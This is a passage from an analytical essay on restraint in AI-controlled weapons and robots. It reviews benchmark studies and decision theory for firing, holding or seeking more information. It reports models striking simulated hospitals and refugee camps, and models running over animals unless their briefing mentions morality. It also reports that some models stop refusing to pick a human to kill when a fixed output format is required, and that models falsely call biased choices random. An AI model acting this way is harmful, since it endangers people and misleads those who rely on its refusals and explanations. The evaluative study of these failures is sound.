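The wording of a request can also cause misses. For *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) built a system to flag violent clips for a security operator. A vision-language model from Alibaba's Qwen family described every four seconds of video in up to 40 words, and other software listed objects, sounds and speech. A language model then used these notes to decide whether the operator should look.

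Mokhtari and colleagues first instructed the describing model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they were visible, but 91% of its descriptions ended with a sentence saying none of these was visible, sometimes directly after describing a gun. When the researchers removed this list from the instructions, only 6% of descriptions contained any denial.

A designer who wanted a careful system might easily write the instructions that failed, because listing the dangers to look for seems prudent. The resulting sentence reads as if the system had checked for those dangers, but anyone who read only the last line of each report would have missed the gun. Similarly, in the Tamir Rice case, the caller's doubts about whether the gun was real never reached the officers.

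The definition of a threat also had a large effect on false alarms. The software marked 715 lines of film dialogue as threatening when the instructions counted giving orders as a threat, but 129 when Mokhtari and colleagues limited the definition to threats of violence.

They also found that letting the deciding model read all the notes at once worked about as well as giving a single model the whole clip with sound. Having the deciding model search the notes worked worse. The searching version raised false alarms on 13 normal clips where the version that read everything did not, and in eight of those it had relied on false object detections. A search for "gun" returned the detector's entry but not the surrounding descriptions that made a gun implausible. The searching version also missed violence in some clips after reading the decisive evidence. The notes for one of these clips listed a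 pistol, machine-gun fire and a man complaining that he had been shot.

The clips came mostly from films and online videos, and 499 of the 799 were violent. Violence makes up far less of what a corridor camera records, so the system's high overall scores are a poor guide to how many of its alerts in a school would be real.

### Robots that guess instead of asking

Abstention matters more when a model controls a machine. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that plan a robot's actions would abstain when given instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The test used 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions written for them. Some instructions referred to an object that was not there. Others asked for "the wooden block" when there were several, or for a keyboard to go inside a cup. To abstain, a model had to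 ask for clarification or acknowledge the problem instead of producing a plan.

| Model | Instructions on which it abstained |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% |

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick fell between the best and worst of these. The middle row shows the only model of the six that its maker designed specifically for robots. On average, the models abstained on 41.3% of the instructions about missing objects, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object, where they usually picked one.

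Ambiguous instructions are the worst kind for these models to handle badly. In a crowd, "stop the man in the grey jacket" may fit four people, and a planner that behaves as these models did would choose one without mentioning the other three. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures and found that the largest group, 964 cases, consisted of arbitrary choices of this kind. In another 430, the model invented a target that was not in the picture.

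Giving the models more time to reason did not help. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning lets a model find a workaround for an instruction it should have questioned. Extra time failed in a similar way before the Kabul drone strike.

Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable, and showing them examples, raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for the robotics model and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, every instruction in the benchmark called for abstention, so a robot that refused to do anything would score 100%. The improved prompts may only have made the models more reluctant to act. A fair test would also include requests the robot should carry out and count how many it wrongly declined.

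### Knowing the rules and following them

Language models do well when asked directly about the laws of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 519 multiple-choice questions based on three US military sources: the Law of War manual, training material on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Scores ranged from 81.1% (Mistral 7B) to 95.4% (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0). Among the newer models, GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3% and Claude 4.5 Haiku 93.1%. The models rarely refused to answer. They did best at identifying facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, and worse at weighing competing values under uncertainty.

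The questions are easier than a real decision. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. Its first option forbids any civilian deaths, its last allows unlimited ones, and the correct option between them requires that the harm not be excessive. Someone who had never read the manual could guess the answer. Another question is about a general's financial disclosure form and doesn't involve the use of force. Most importantly, the questions name the rule at issue, whereas a commander looking at a map has to work out which rule applies.

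Simulations test whether a model applies a rule without being reminded of it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 for each of three models. In each run, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five were strikes on plainly civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

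| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About a third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 17% |

GPT-4o shared the top score on the ARMOR questions, yet it attacked a civilian target in about one simulation in three. Gemini 2.5 scored 94.1% on the questions and attacked a civilian target in one simulation in six. A high score did not ensure that either model followed the rules every time. The strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties expected from a strike on each civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

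In each simulation, six countries chose three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time, compared with about 17%, or 42 civilian strikes per simulation, for random picks from the menu. The models clearly avoided such targets, but not reliably enough, since a hospital needs to be safe every time.

Drinkall points out that half of the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. Without one, nobody can tell whether the models were more or less restrained than officers playing the same game. The simulation also labelled every target correctly, so it tested willingness to attack a known hospital but not mistakes of fact, such as taking a hospital for a barracks.

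### Newer models, and what changes their restraint

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models newer than those Drinkall tested, using 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the law of war at 92.0% of the points where it applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three large models with downloadable weights scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small ones that fit on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and sometimes recommended striking hospitals without mentioning their protected status.

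The small models matter because a drone or robot that loses its radio link can run only what fits on its own hardware. To fit a model onto weak hardware, engineers often store its internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues reduced the precision from 16 bits to four, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even then, the small models took an average of 17 to 20 seconds per decision, against a limit of five seconds.

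The three language models that graded the answers, using checklists by military lawyers, were also among the nine models tested. This conflict of interest casts some doubt on the ranking at the top, but hardly any on the gap between 92% and 31%. All of these models have successors that the benchmark has not tested.

Models that broke the law in *WARBENCH* had usually failed to mention the rule that applied. This helps explain the contrast with the ARMOR questions, which supply the rule. It may also explain why reasoning helped in *WARBENCH*, which calls it a highly effective safeguard, but hurt in the robot test. Thinking for longer gives a model more chances to remember that hospitals are protected, but no new information about which of three wooden blocks the user meant.

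Mentioning morality in a model's instructions can greatly reduce the harm it causes. In the *HarvestBench* experiment (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026), nine language models directed a corn harvest by tractor. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or use extra fuel to swerve. All six reasoning models killed more than 84% of the animals when the briefing did not mention morality, and five of the six killed fewer than 6% when it did. Every model avoided rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so an inability to steer does not explain the deaths.

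The models were the same in both conditions, so a supplier could report either figure for the same product, depending on the briefing it used. Restraint that depends on a paragraph of instructions can also disappear when an operator shortens them. A buyer would need to know the kill rate under the instructions the machine will actually receive.

### Forced choices between people

White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) did not let models decline to choose. Each of its 20 scenarios presented four people who were identical except for one attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or phone brand. The model had to pick one to kill in the military scenarios, or one to save in the rescue scenarios. An unbiased model would pick each person 25% of the time, but all 15 models deviated from that rate across more than 1.35 million runs. The most biased, Grok 4.1, chose obese people as targets at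 3.9 times the unbiased rate, or nearly always.

Model outputs often described a choice as random, even when the model picked the same nationality or religion more than 40% of the time across hundreds of runs. These explanations, like those of Taylor's officers, are a poor guide to behaviour.

White Circle ran every scenario twice, once with free-text answers and once with answers in a fixed, machine-readable format, which is how other software usually receives a model's output. The table gives refusal rates in the military scenarios for some of the newer models.

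| Model | Free text | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.3 | 96% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not select a human target in any chat test, but it never refused to select one when it ran inside a larger system that required a fixed output format. Claude Opus 4.6 kept refusing in both formats, so the change in format makes only some models stop refusing. Engineers who rely on refusal as a safeguard have to test it in the format the finished system will use.

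It is unclear how the biases KillBench found would affect real threat judgments. The benchmark measures how a model breaks a tie between four otherwise identical people. None of them poses a threat and there is no correct answer, so it cannot measure false alarms or misses. If one person were holding a rifle and three were holding groceries, that evidence might outweigh any preference about nationality, but KillBench did not test this. If bias does affect real decisions, the effect would be largest in the cases where someone might wrongly shoot, because the evidence in those cases is nearly balanced, as when a man is holding a phone that might be a gun.

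## Calculating when to fire, hold or seek more information

Suppose a vision system estimates a 70% chance that a man is a threat. A machine near a weapon still needs a rule for turning that estimate into an action. Decision theory provides one, which weights each possible error by its probability and the harm it would cause. The calculation is simple, but assigning values to the harms and obtaining a trustworthy probability are much harder.

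### The firing threshold

Let q be the probability that a person is a real threat, W the cost of shooting someone harmless, and M the cost of failing to stop a real threat. If the machine fires, it shoots a harmless person with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is W(1 − q). If it holds fire, the expected cost is Mq. Firing costs less when

W(1 − q) < Mq, which rearranges to q > W / (W + M).

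If the two errors are equally bad, the firing threshold is 0.5, and the machine shoots the man in the example. If a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 0.9, and the machine holds fire. The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a life.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of this rule, in which W and M each measure how much worse the wrong action is than the right one. In the shooter task, for example, W is 25 points (20 lost plus 5 forgone) and M is 50, which gives the one-in-three threshold mentioned earlier.

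Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Suppose a designer sets W at 100, then records a gain of 100 if the machine fires and a bystander survives, and a loss of 100 if it does not fire and the same bystander dies. This counts one life twice, so M becomes 200 instead of 100, and the designer unintentionally lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33.

The simple formula also assumes that a shot stops the attacker and endangers nobody else. If only half of shots come in time to prevent the harm, firing at a real threat saves only half of M on average, and the threshold rises to 0.67 when wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally harmful. The risk of hitting bystanders raises the threshold further, and most of the shots that Philadelphia officers fired missed the suspect.

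### Waiting as a third option

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, which engineers now call the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, with two classes, the system should answer only when the expected penalty for being wrong is lower than the penalty for declining. If either error carries a penalty of 100, and waiting or asking a human carries a penalty of 5, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%.

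| Action | Expected cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100(1 − q) | q is above 0.95 |
| Hold fire | 100q | q is below 0.05 |
| Seek more information | 5 | q is in between |

For the man at 70%, firing has an expected loss of 30, holding fire 70 and waiting 5. A machine that could only fire or hold would shoot him. Adding the option to wait would make it look again, with no change in the value assigned to his life. An option to wait with a low expected loss can therefore produce more restraint than a large change in W.

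The expected loss from waiting has to include whatever goes wrong afterwards, which designers can easily leave out. If the machine asks a human who makes a mistake with a loss of 100 in 4% of cases, the expected loss from waiting rises from 5 to 9, and the thresholds move to 0.91 and 0.09. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a similar formula for robots that defer to a fallback, and states that it assumes a fixed loss and ignores failures of the fallback itself.

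*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same idea to robots that must carry out a spoken or written instruction, ask a question or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot minimizes its expected penalty by acting when the chance that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95%), refusing when that chance is below 40% and asking in between.

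Derner configured the system using household instructions, then tested it unchanged in two new settings, using text descriptions rather than physical robots. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but that result is still consistent with a true error rate of about 2%, which would be far too high for a weapon. On household tasks, its average penalty was significantly lower than that of a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties and an unguarded agent in all 18 comparisons. In the new settings, it was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly worse.

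### When delay is dangerous

A fixed cost of waiting is unrealistic near an attacker, because delay does little harm if the person is harmless and may be fatal if the person is not. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies from case to case. Suppose that waiting costs 1 plus 20q. Firing is then better than waiting when

100(1 − q) < 1 + 20q, which rearranges to q > 99/120 = 0.825.

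The firing threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.825, although neither the evidence nor the value placed on anyone's life has changed. The threshold for holding fire without checking also drops, from 0.05 to 0.0125. Checking someone who is probably harmless now carries an expected loss of about 1 instead of 5, so the machine should check such people more often.

The next table varies the urgency, which is the extra loss from waiting if the threat is real. The loss from either error is still 100, and the basic loss from waiting is still 1.

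| Extra cost of delay if the threat is real | Fire above | Hold below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.825 | 0.0125 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 98 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, waiting is never worthwhile, so the machine chooses only between firing and holding. Urgency cannot lower the firing threshold below W/(W + M), because firing has to be better than holding as well as waiting. If W is nine times M, the threshold is 0.9 even in an extreme emergency. Anyone who says that lack of time justified firing at a 30% probability of a threat is therefore also claiming that a missed threat is more than twice as bad as a wrongful shooting.

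Urgency is partly a result of earlier decisions. A sentry gun beside a door may have one second to respond to a running man, while the same gun placed fifty metres behind a fence has ten seconds if he runs at five metres a second. The people who put the gun by the door in effect lowered its firing threshold. An investigator who asks only whether the machine made the best choice in its last second will miss the decision about where to put it.

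### A machine with no life to protect

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that armed robots could eventually spare more civilians than human soldiers do, partly because robots need not defend themselves. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* proposes replacing "shoot first" with a "first-do-no-harm" strategy, in which the machine accepts risk to itself to protect people who may be harmless.

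The formula shows how much more certain a robot should be than an officer before firing. If an officer alone with a possible gunman values both their lives at 100, the threshold for firing is 0.5. If a robot valued at 1 replaces the officer, the threshold rises to 0.99. Waiting is also less risky, so the robot can move closer or ask the man to drop the object. Unlike an officer, it could even let him shoot first and treat the shot as evidence.

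The advantage is much smaller if other people are in danger. Suppose the gunman threatens both the officer and a bystander, so that M is 200 and the threshold is 0.33. Replacing the officer with a robot raises the threshold only to about 0.5, because the bystander still needs protection. Arkin's argument is therefore close to decisive in an evacuated building but much weaker in a crowded school, where a robot might have no more time than an officer would.

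*The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020) says that commanders could sacrifice robots to protect noncombatants and friendly forces. But military robots will often work beside soldiers. When a robot guards a squad, the soldiers' lives count towards M, so the robot's threshold may be no higher than the soldiers' own. An army that is short of robots may also have them protect themselves.

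Arkin's benchmark is that robots should obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, without getting worse at their missions. A stricter threshold for firing would not achieve both on its own, so the robot would also need better sensors or more time. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors and to avoid the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief. Current vision-language models do not support the second expectation, because their prior assumptions can override what an image shows.

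### Choosing the costs

No sensor can measure W or M. Derner describes the costs in *CATWAY* as preferences that the operator sets, and *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* also leaves them to the practitioner. Armies already make comparable choices. Drinkall writes that the "non-combatant casualty value" in American military practice sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous weapon could derive the weights itself. Before deciding whether to fire, it would simulate the situation with different levels of force protection (the safety of its own side) and proportionality (the balance between civilian harm and military gain). A simulation that estimates how many people each choice would kill still cannot determine how many civilian deaths are acceptable to protect a soldier. Someone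 has to choose the method that produces the weights, and that choice is harder to find and challenge when it is built into a simulation.

Leaving the costs unstated does not avoid the problem either. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models make predictions, such as whether a loan would be approved or a hotel booking cancelled, then either act on each prediction or escalate it to a human. They told the models how likely each prediction was to be correct, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53%. A straight-line estimate put Llama 3.3 70B above a 50% escalation rate at any accuracy. Nobody had chosen these thresholds, and neither a model's size nor its family predicted them.

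Telling a model the penalties for its choices helped only partly. When the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for escalating, the model should have acted only if its chance of being right was above 75%. Stating that ratio raised a small Qwen model's share of correct choices from 62% to 64%, and adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. The researchers then trained the model to write out the calculation, and its choices became almost perfect, even on a kind of task missing from its training. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, its calculations used made-up figures and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

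A few lines of ordinary code can compare a probability with a threshold correctly every time. A language model may help to estimate q, but a designer has little reason to let it choose the threshold or do the comparison.

### Checking and correcting the probability

All of these rules fail if q is wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a system that overstates its probabilities by a constant amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. If it states 95% when the true probability is 85%, it will fire even though the expected loss from firing is 15 and the loss from waiting is 5.

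To measure calibration, testers sort cases into bands, often ten, by stated probability. They then compare the average probability in each band with the share of cases in that band that turned out to be threats. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

A system can have a low average calibration error and still be badly wrong about the people it would shoot. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 people, the system gives 950 of them a 2% chance of being a threat, and 2% of them are. It gives the other 50 a 98% chance, but only 30 of them are threats. The expected calibration error is only 0.019, because the 950 accurate estimates dominate the average. Yet with a firing threshold of 0.95, the system would shoot 20 harmless people, compared with the one expected from its estimates. A buyer should therefore ask for the calibration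 error among cases above the firing threshold.

Errors can also cancel out across conditions. In the escalation study, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low in some conditions and up to 27 too high in others.

Temperature scaling is the standard correction. Engineers divide the system's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that the resulting probabilities best fit the outcomes of cases the system did not train on. For a yes-or-no decision, a temperature of 2 turns a stated 99% into 91% and a stated 60% into 55%. The correction doesn't change how cases rank, so it can't help the system tell a phone from a gun. It only makes the probabilities match outcomes more closely, and only for cases like those used to fit it. Derner cites evidence that corrections of this general kind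 made calibration worse in about a third of transfers from one domain to another.

Threats often become rarer or more common in a new setting but look the same as before, and Elkan gives an exact formula for adjusting a detector's probabilities when this happens. If a detector trained on equal numbers of guns and phones is used where only one object in a thousand is a gun, an object it rates 95% likely to be a gun has only about a 2% chance of being one. The school gun detectors have this base-rate problem. Correcting for it can move a case from above the firing threshold to below the threshold for checking.

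An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately and whose outputs they average. If five models put the probability that an object is a gun at 99%, 98%, 97%, 60% and 40%, the average is 79%, and the machine waits. A reviewer can also see from the disagreement that the case is doubtful. But models trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes. If none of the pictures showed a folding umbrella, all five models might confidently classify one as a gun.

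Engineers often ask a language model the same question several times and count the answers. A model that gives a different answer 5% of the time will still give ten identical answers in a row in 60% of tests, so ten identical answers don't rule out occasional different ones. Derner found that with two of the six model configurations, a system relying on these counts alone never carried out a clear instruction. The system worked better when it also used graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

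### Cases unlike the training data

A system can be unsure because a case is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these as reasons for declining to answer. If a case is ambiguous, such as an object that could be a phone or a gun, a good model should give it a middling probability. An unfamiliar case is unlike anything in the training data, and a model may give it a probability of 99% because it has never learned otherwise.

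Hendrickx and colleagues explain that unfamiliar cases can come from broken sensors, gradual changes in the world or people trying to fool the system. Armed machines will face all of these, especially in war, where enemies have good reason to disguise themselves. A separate filter can measure how closely a new image resembles the training images and stop those that differ too much before the main model gives an answer. Engineers can add such a filter to an existing detector, but it can detect only the kinds of difference it measures. It might reject an image from a fogged lens but accept a clear picture of a toy gun that resembles the real guns in the training images.

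Vision-language models may need several kinds of check. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model abstain by adjusting a few of its internal features. This worked best when the question did not fit the image or the answers offered. When the right answer was missing from the list, ordinary uncertainty scores did about as well.

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate that other methods only estimate. Engineers first set aside cases with known answers and score how badly each fits its true label. The system then scores a new case against every possible label and drops any label whose score is worse than nearly all the earlier scores. With the error rate set to 5%, the remaining labels will include the true one 95% of the time.

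A detector with two labels, "gun" and "harmless", may keep one label, both or neither. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a rule for abstaining, under which the detector answers only if exactly one label remains. Keeping both means the case is ambiguous, and keeping neither means it looks unlike the examples the detector learned from.

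The 5% is easy to misread, because it applies to all cases and not to those where the system commits itself. An answer that includes both labels can never be wrong. If the system keeps both labels in 80% of cases and one label in the other 20%, all the errors fall in the 20%, and a quarter of its definite answers are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the formula as

error rate among single answers = (ε − P(neither)) / P(one),

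where ε is the error setting. Here that is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

The guarantee is also an average over everyone, so where guns are rare, a detector that calls everyone harmless can meet a 95% target while missing every gun. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the average does not carry over to subgroups, so the system could, for instance, be much less reliable for people with dark skin. Engineers can calibrate separately for guns and harmless objects, or for groups they have identified in advance. Even then, most alarms could be false where guns are rare. The firing rule needs the probability that a particular person is a threat, which conformal prediction does not provide.

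The most important assumption behind conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is exchangeability, meaning that new and earlier cases could have come in any order from the same source. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system can meet a 90% target by including the correct label for familiar cases while systematically missing it for unfamiliar ones.

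Medical studies show how badly coverage can fall. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models of chronic kidney disease were meant to include the right answer 90% of the time, but did so only 22% to 25% of the time in a new group of patients. Two of the models gave a single answer for nearly every patient and were wrong about roughly three in four. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of Covid-19, coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% in validation and from 12% to 100% after conditions changed.

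A hospital that tracks these rates will know something is wrong when they fall, but a weapon's operator may not learn whether a person it killed was armed until much later, if at all. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to a fixed camera whose alerts humans check every day than to a drone over a new battlefield.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A system that combines several sources can produce a dangerously high q from weak evidence. Bayes' rule lets the system multiply the odds of a threat by the strength of each new piece of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Suppose one person in 100 is a threat, so the odds are 1 to 99. A caller reports a gun and a camera detector raises an alert, and each multiplies the odds by 20. The odds become 400 to 99, and q is 80%.

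Then a radio message also mentions a gun. If the software treats it as a new witness's report, q rises to nearly 99%, and a machine with a 95% threshold switches from seeking information to firing. If the radio operator was only repeating the caller, q should have stayed at 80%.

Elkan discusses this error in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every feature as independent. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, though they usually rank cases correctly, so Elkan recommends finding the working threshold by experiment. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) similarly concludes that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Tuning the thresholds helps only if the cues overlap in the field as they did in the tests.

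A system should record where each report came from, so that software could mark repeated reports as copies. Software would have more trouble recognising that an earlier warning had led an analyst to mistake a water container for explosives. Before the Kabul drone strike, eight hours of surveillance added much less independent evidence than it seemed to, because the initial warning influenced how analysts interpreted what they saw.

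### Models that answer too readily

A model that commits to answers too readily may still contain useful information about when it is wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on 5,314 questions about American case law. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cited another case, and the model had to pick, from five options, what the cited case had decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from a different case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none".

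Six ordinary language models picked a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those altered questions. Four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text, picked a wrong option in 30% to 61%. The most cautious of these, Jev, also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have a right answer.

The decision models' probabilities were more useful than their answers. In comparisons between an altered question and one with a right answer, the best decision model gave the altered question the higher probability of "none" about 89% of the time and the worst did so 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores follow bell curves, 89% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, which is between the d′ of students who had 630 milliseconds in the shooter task and that of students who had 750.

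The best model by this measure, Perplexity's pplx-decider, still picked a wrong option in 57% of the altered questions when left to choose its own answers. Without changing the model, a user could cut that to 42% by treating a lower probability of "none" as enough to abstain, but would then wrongly reject 4.2% of the good questions instead of 1.8%. A poor record of abstaining, like that of the robot planners described earlier, therefore does not prove that a model lacks a usable estimate of its own uncertainty.

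A second model can also reduce errors. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave wrong citations on 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the rate fell to 9.4%, but unnecessary human reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of questions. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all questions to a human.

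That last result should worry anyone who hopes to put such a model near a weapon. When a model has moderate sensitivity and errors are heavily penalized, the right policy is to defer most of the time, and a wrongful death is surely worse than ten unnecessary reviews. Legal passages also don't change while a lawyer checks them, and nobody had disguised the right answer. The study supports using a model's probabilities to decide when to ask for help, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work when the model is assessing a man in a dark street.

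Demir argues that lawyers and firms, not vendors, should decide how much risk of a wrong citation to accept. With a weapon, a false alarm harms the person targeted, who has no say in how much risk to accept. That is a reason to have a public authority set the threshold and to prevent either the vendor or the operator from lowering it alone.

### Harms that should not have a price

Some critics would reject the whole calculation. Suppose a man might be carrying a bomb that would kill 1,000 people, and there is no time to check. If every life counts equally, W is 1 and M is 1,000, so under the formula a machine should shoot him if the chance of a bomb exceeds about one in a thousand. A machine that followed this rule could kill hundreds of innocent people for every bomber it stopped. Many people would say it is wrong to shoot a man who is almost certainly harmless, however large the possible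 disaster.

A designer can answer this objection by putting limits around the calculation. The machine could be barred from firing below a probability of 0.95, whatever M is, and from ever firing at someone who is surrendering. It would then compare expected harms only among the remaining actions. The 0.95 floor still weighs one harm against another, since it treats a wrongful shooting as at least 19 times as bad as a missed threat, but a frightened commander cannot lower it by assuming a larger bomb. Fixed limits are also easier to inspect than a set of weights, and engineers can build some of them into hardware.

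Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, proposes that machines use different standards for different actions. A drone could navigate on probabilities, but before using lethal force it would have to meet the stricter standard of knowledge, which requires a belief to be true because of a reliable ability rather than luck. Devitt suggests that a drone left with only its own camera after losing its other sources might have to withdraw. This rule is useful because it treats missing evidence as a reason to stop, even if the camera data alone gives 99% confidence. However, the drone cannot check at the moment of firing whether its belief is true, so in practice the standard depends on its test record, which is also probabilistic evidence.

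Most fixed rules still depend on uncertain judgments. A rule against shooting people who surrender works only if the machine can recognise surrender, and its designers must decide how much confidence to require. A ban on machines firing at people at all needs no such estimate. It would also respect an intuition many people share. *Robots and Respect*, by Sparrow, describes this as the sense that there is something morally wrong with robots killing people, even when it is clear who is responsible.

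## Designing machines to delay, use less force and stop safely

A firing threshold affects only the decision to fire. Designers can build in restraint well before that decision by choosing what the machine carries, where it may act and what it tries first. They can also decide what it does when a part fails.

### Leaving the weapon off

An unarmed robot cannot shoot anyone by mistake, but it can still look round a corner, carry a phone to a hostage-taker or show officers that the object in his hand is not a weapon. Leaving the robot unarmed restrains it without relying on a sensor to trigger the restraint, and a software fault cannot undo it.

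People can undo this restraint, though, as the Dallas police did when they put explosives on a bomb-disposal robot. EFF argues that whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on law, and those commitments can change. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, said it was "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban military customers from arming its drones. A manufacturer that wants the restraint to last can leave out mounting points and the wiring a release mechanism would need.

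### Limits on place, time and target

An armed machine can keep its weapon locked except inside a mapped area, during set hours or against one kind of object. These limits reduce the number of harmless people it can misjudge. Suppose a guard robot would wrongly fire at one in 10,000 of the harmless people it encounters. It would make that error about once every 20 hours at an entrance where 500 people pass every hour, but only about once every 1,000 nights in a fenced yard that ten people enter each night.

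The limits fail when someone enters a place that the designers assumed was empty, or when jamming makes the machine misjudge its own position. A limit on target type also does not protect people beside the target, as at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Devitt considers a child who walks into a building after a missile has been launched at it, and asks whether the missile should be able to abort by itself. If it can, the limits should apply for as long as it can still turn away.

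### Evidence from independent sources

A designer can require two kinds of evidence before the weapon unlocks, such as a camera detection and a separate radar or human report. Suppose two detectors each give a false alarm for 1% of harmless people. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.01%. But if 0.2% of people carry an object that triggers both, such as a realistic toy gun, the joint rate is about 0.2%, or 20 times as high. Requiring both detections also means missing more guns, because two independent detectors that each detect 90% of guns will both detect only 81%.

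Devitt describes a tank crew whose belief is true only by luck. An enemy has taken over the crew's data feed and made it show civilians in front of a building. Civilians happen to be there, but the feed would have shown them anyway. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed testing whether a belief would change if the facts did. Engineers can apply this test to a gun detector by digitally removing the gun from a picture and checking that the alarm stops. If the alarm continues, the detector was responding to something else.

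### Using an expendable machine to gain time

When the evidence is unclear and nobody else is in immediate danger, a robot can wait, move back, light the scene or ask the person to put the object down. Justin Marston, chief executive of Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company that stations drones in schools, told KERA that "nobody cares when a drone gets shot" (*North Texas school districts look to technology to secure campuses*, 2025). He wants the drones to scout ahead while armed guards stay behind.

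The same hardware can improve or ruin the evidence. A steady lamp helps a camera, but a strobe light meant to disorient an attacker can spoil the picture, and a siren can drown out the order to drop the gun. Moving back can also put the person's hands out of view. The drone is expendable, but shots fired at it can hit people behind it. EFF asks what happens if a gunman fires at a small moving drone while students are running away behind it. A robot used to draw fire, or at risk of drawing it, needs a wall behind it.

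### Graded responses

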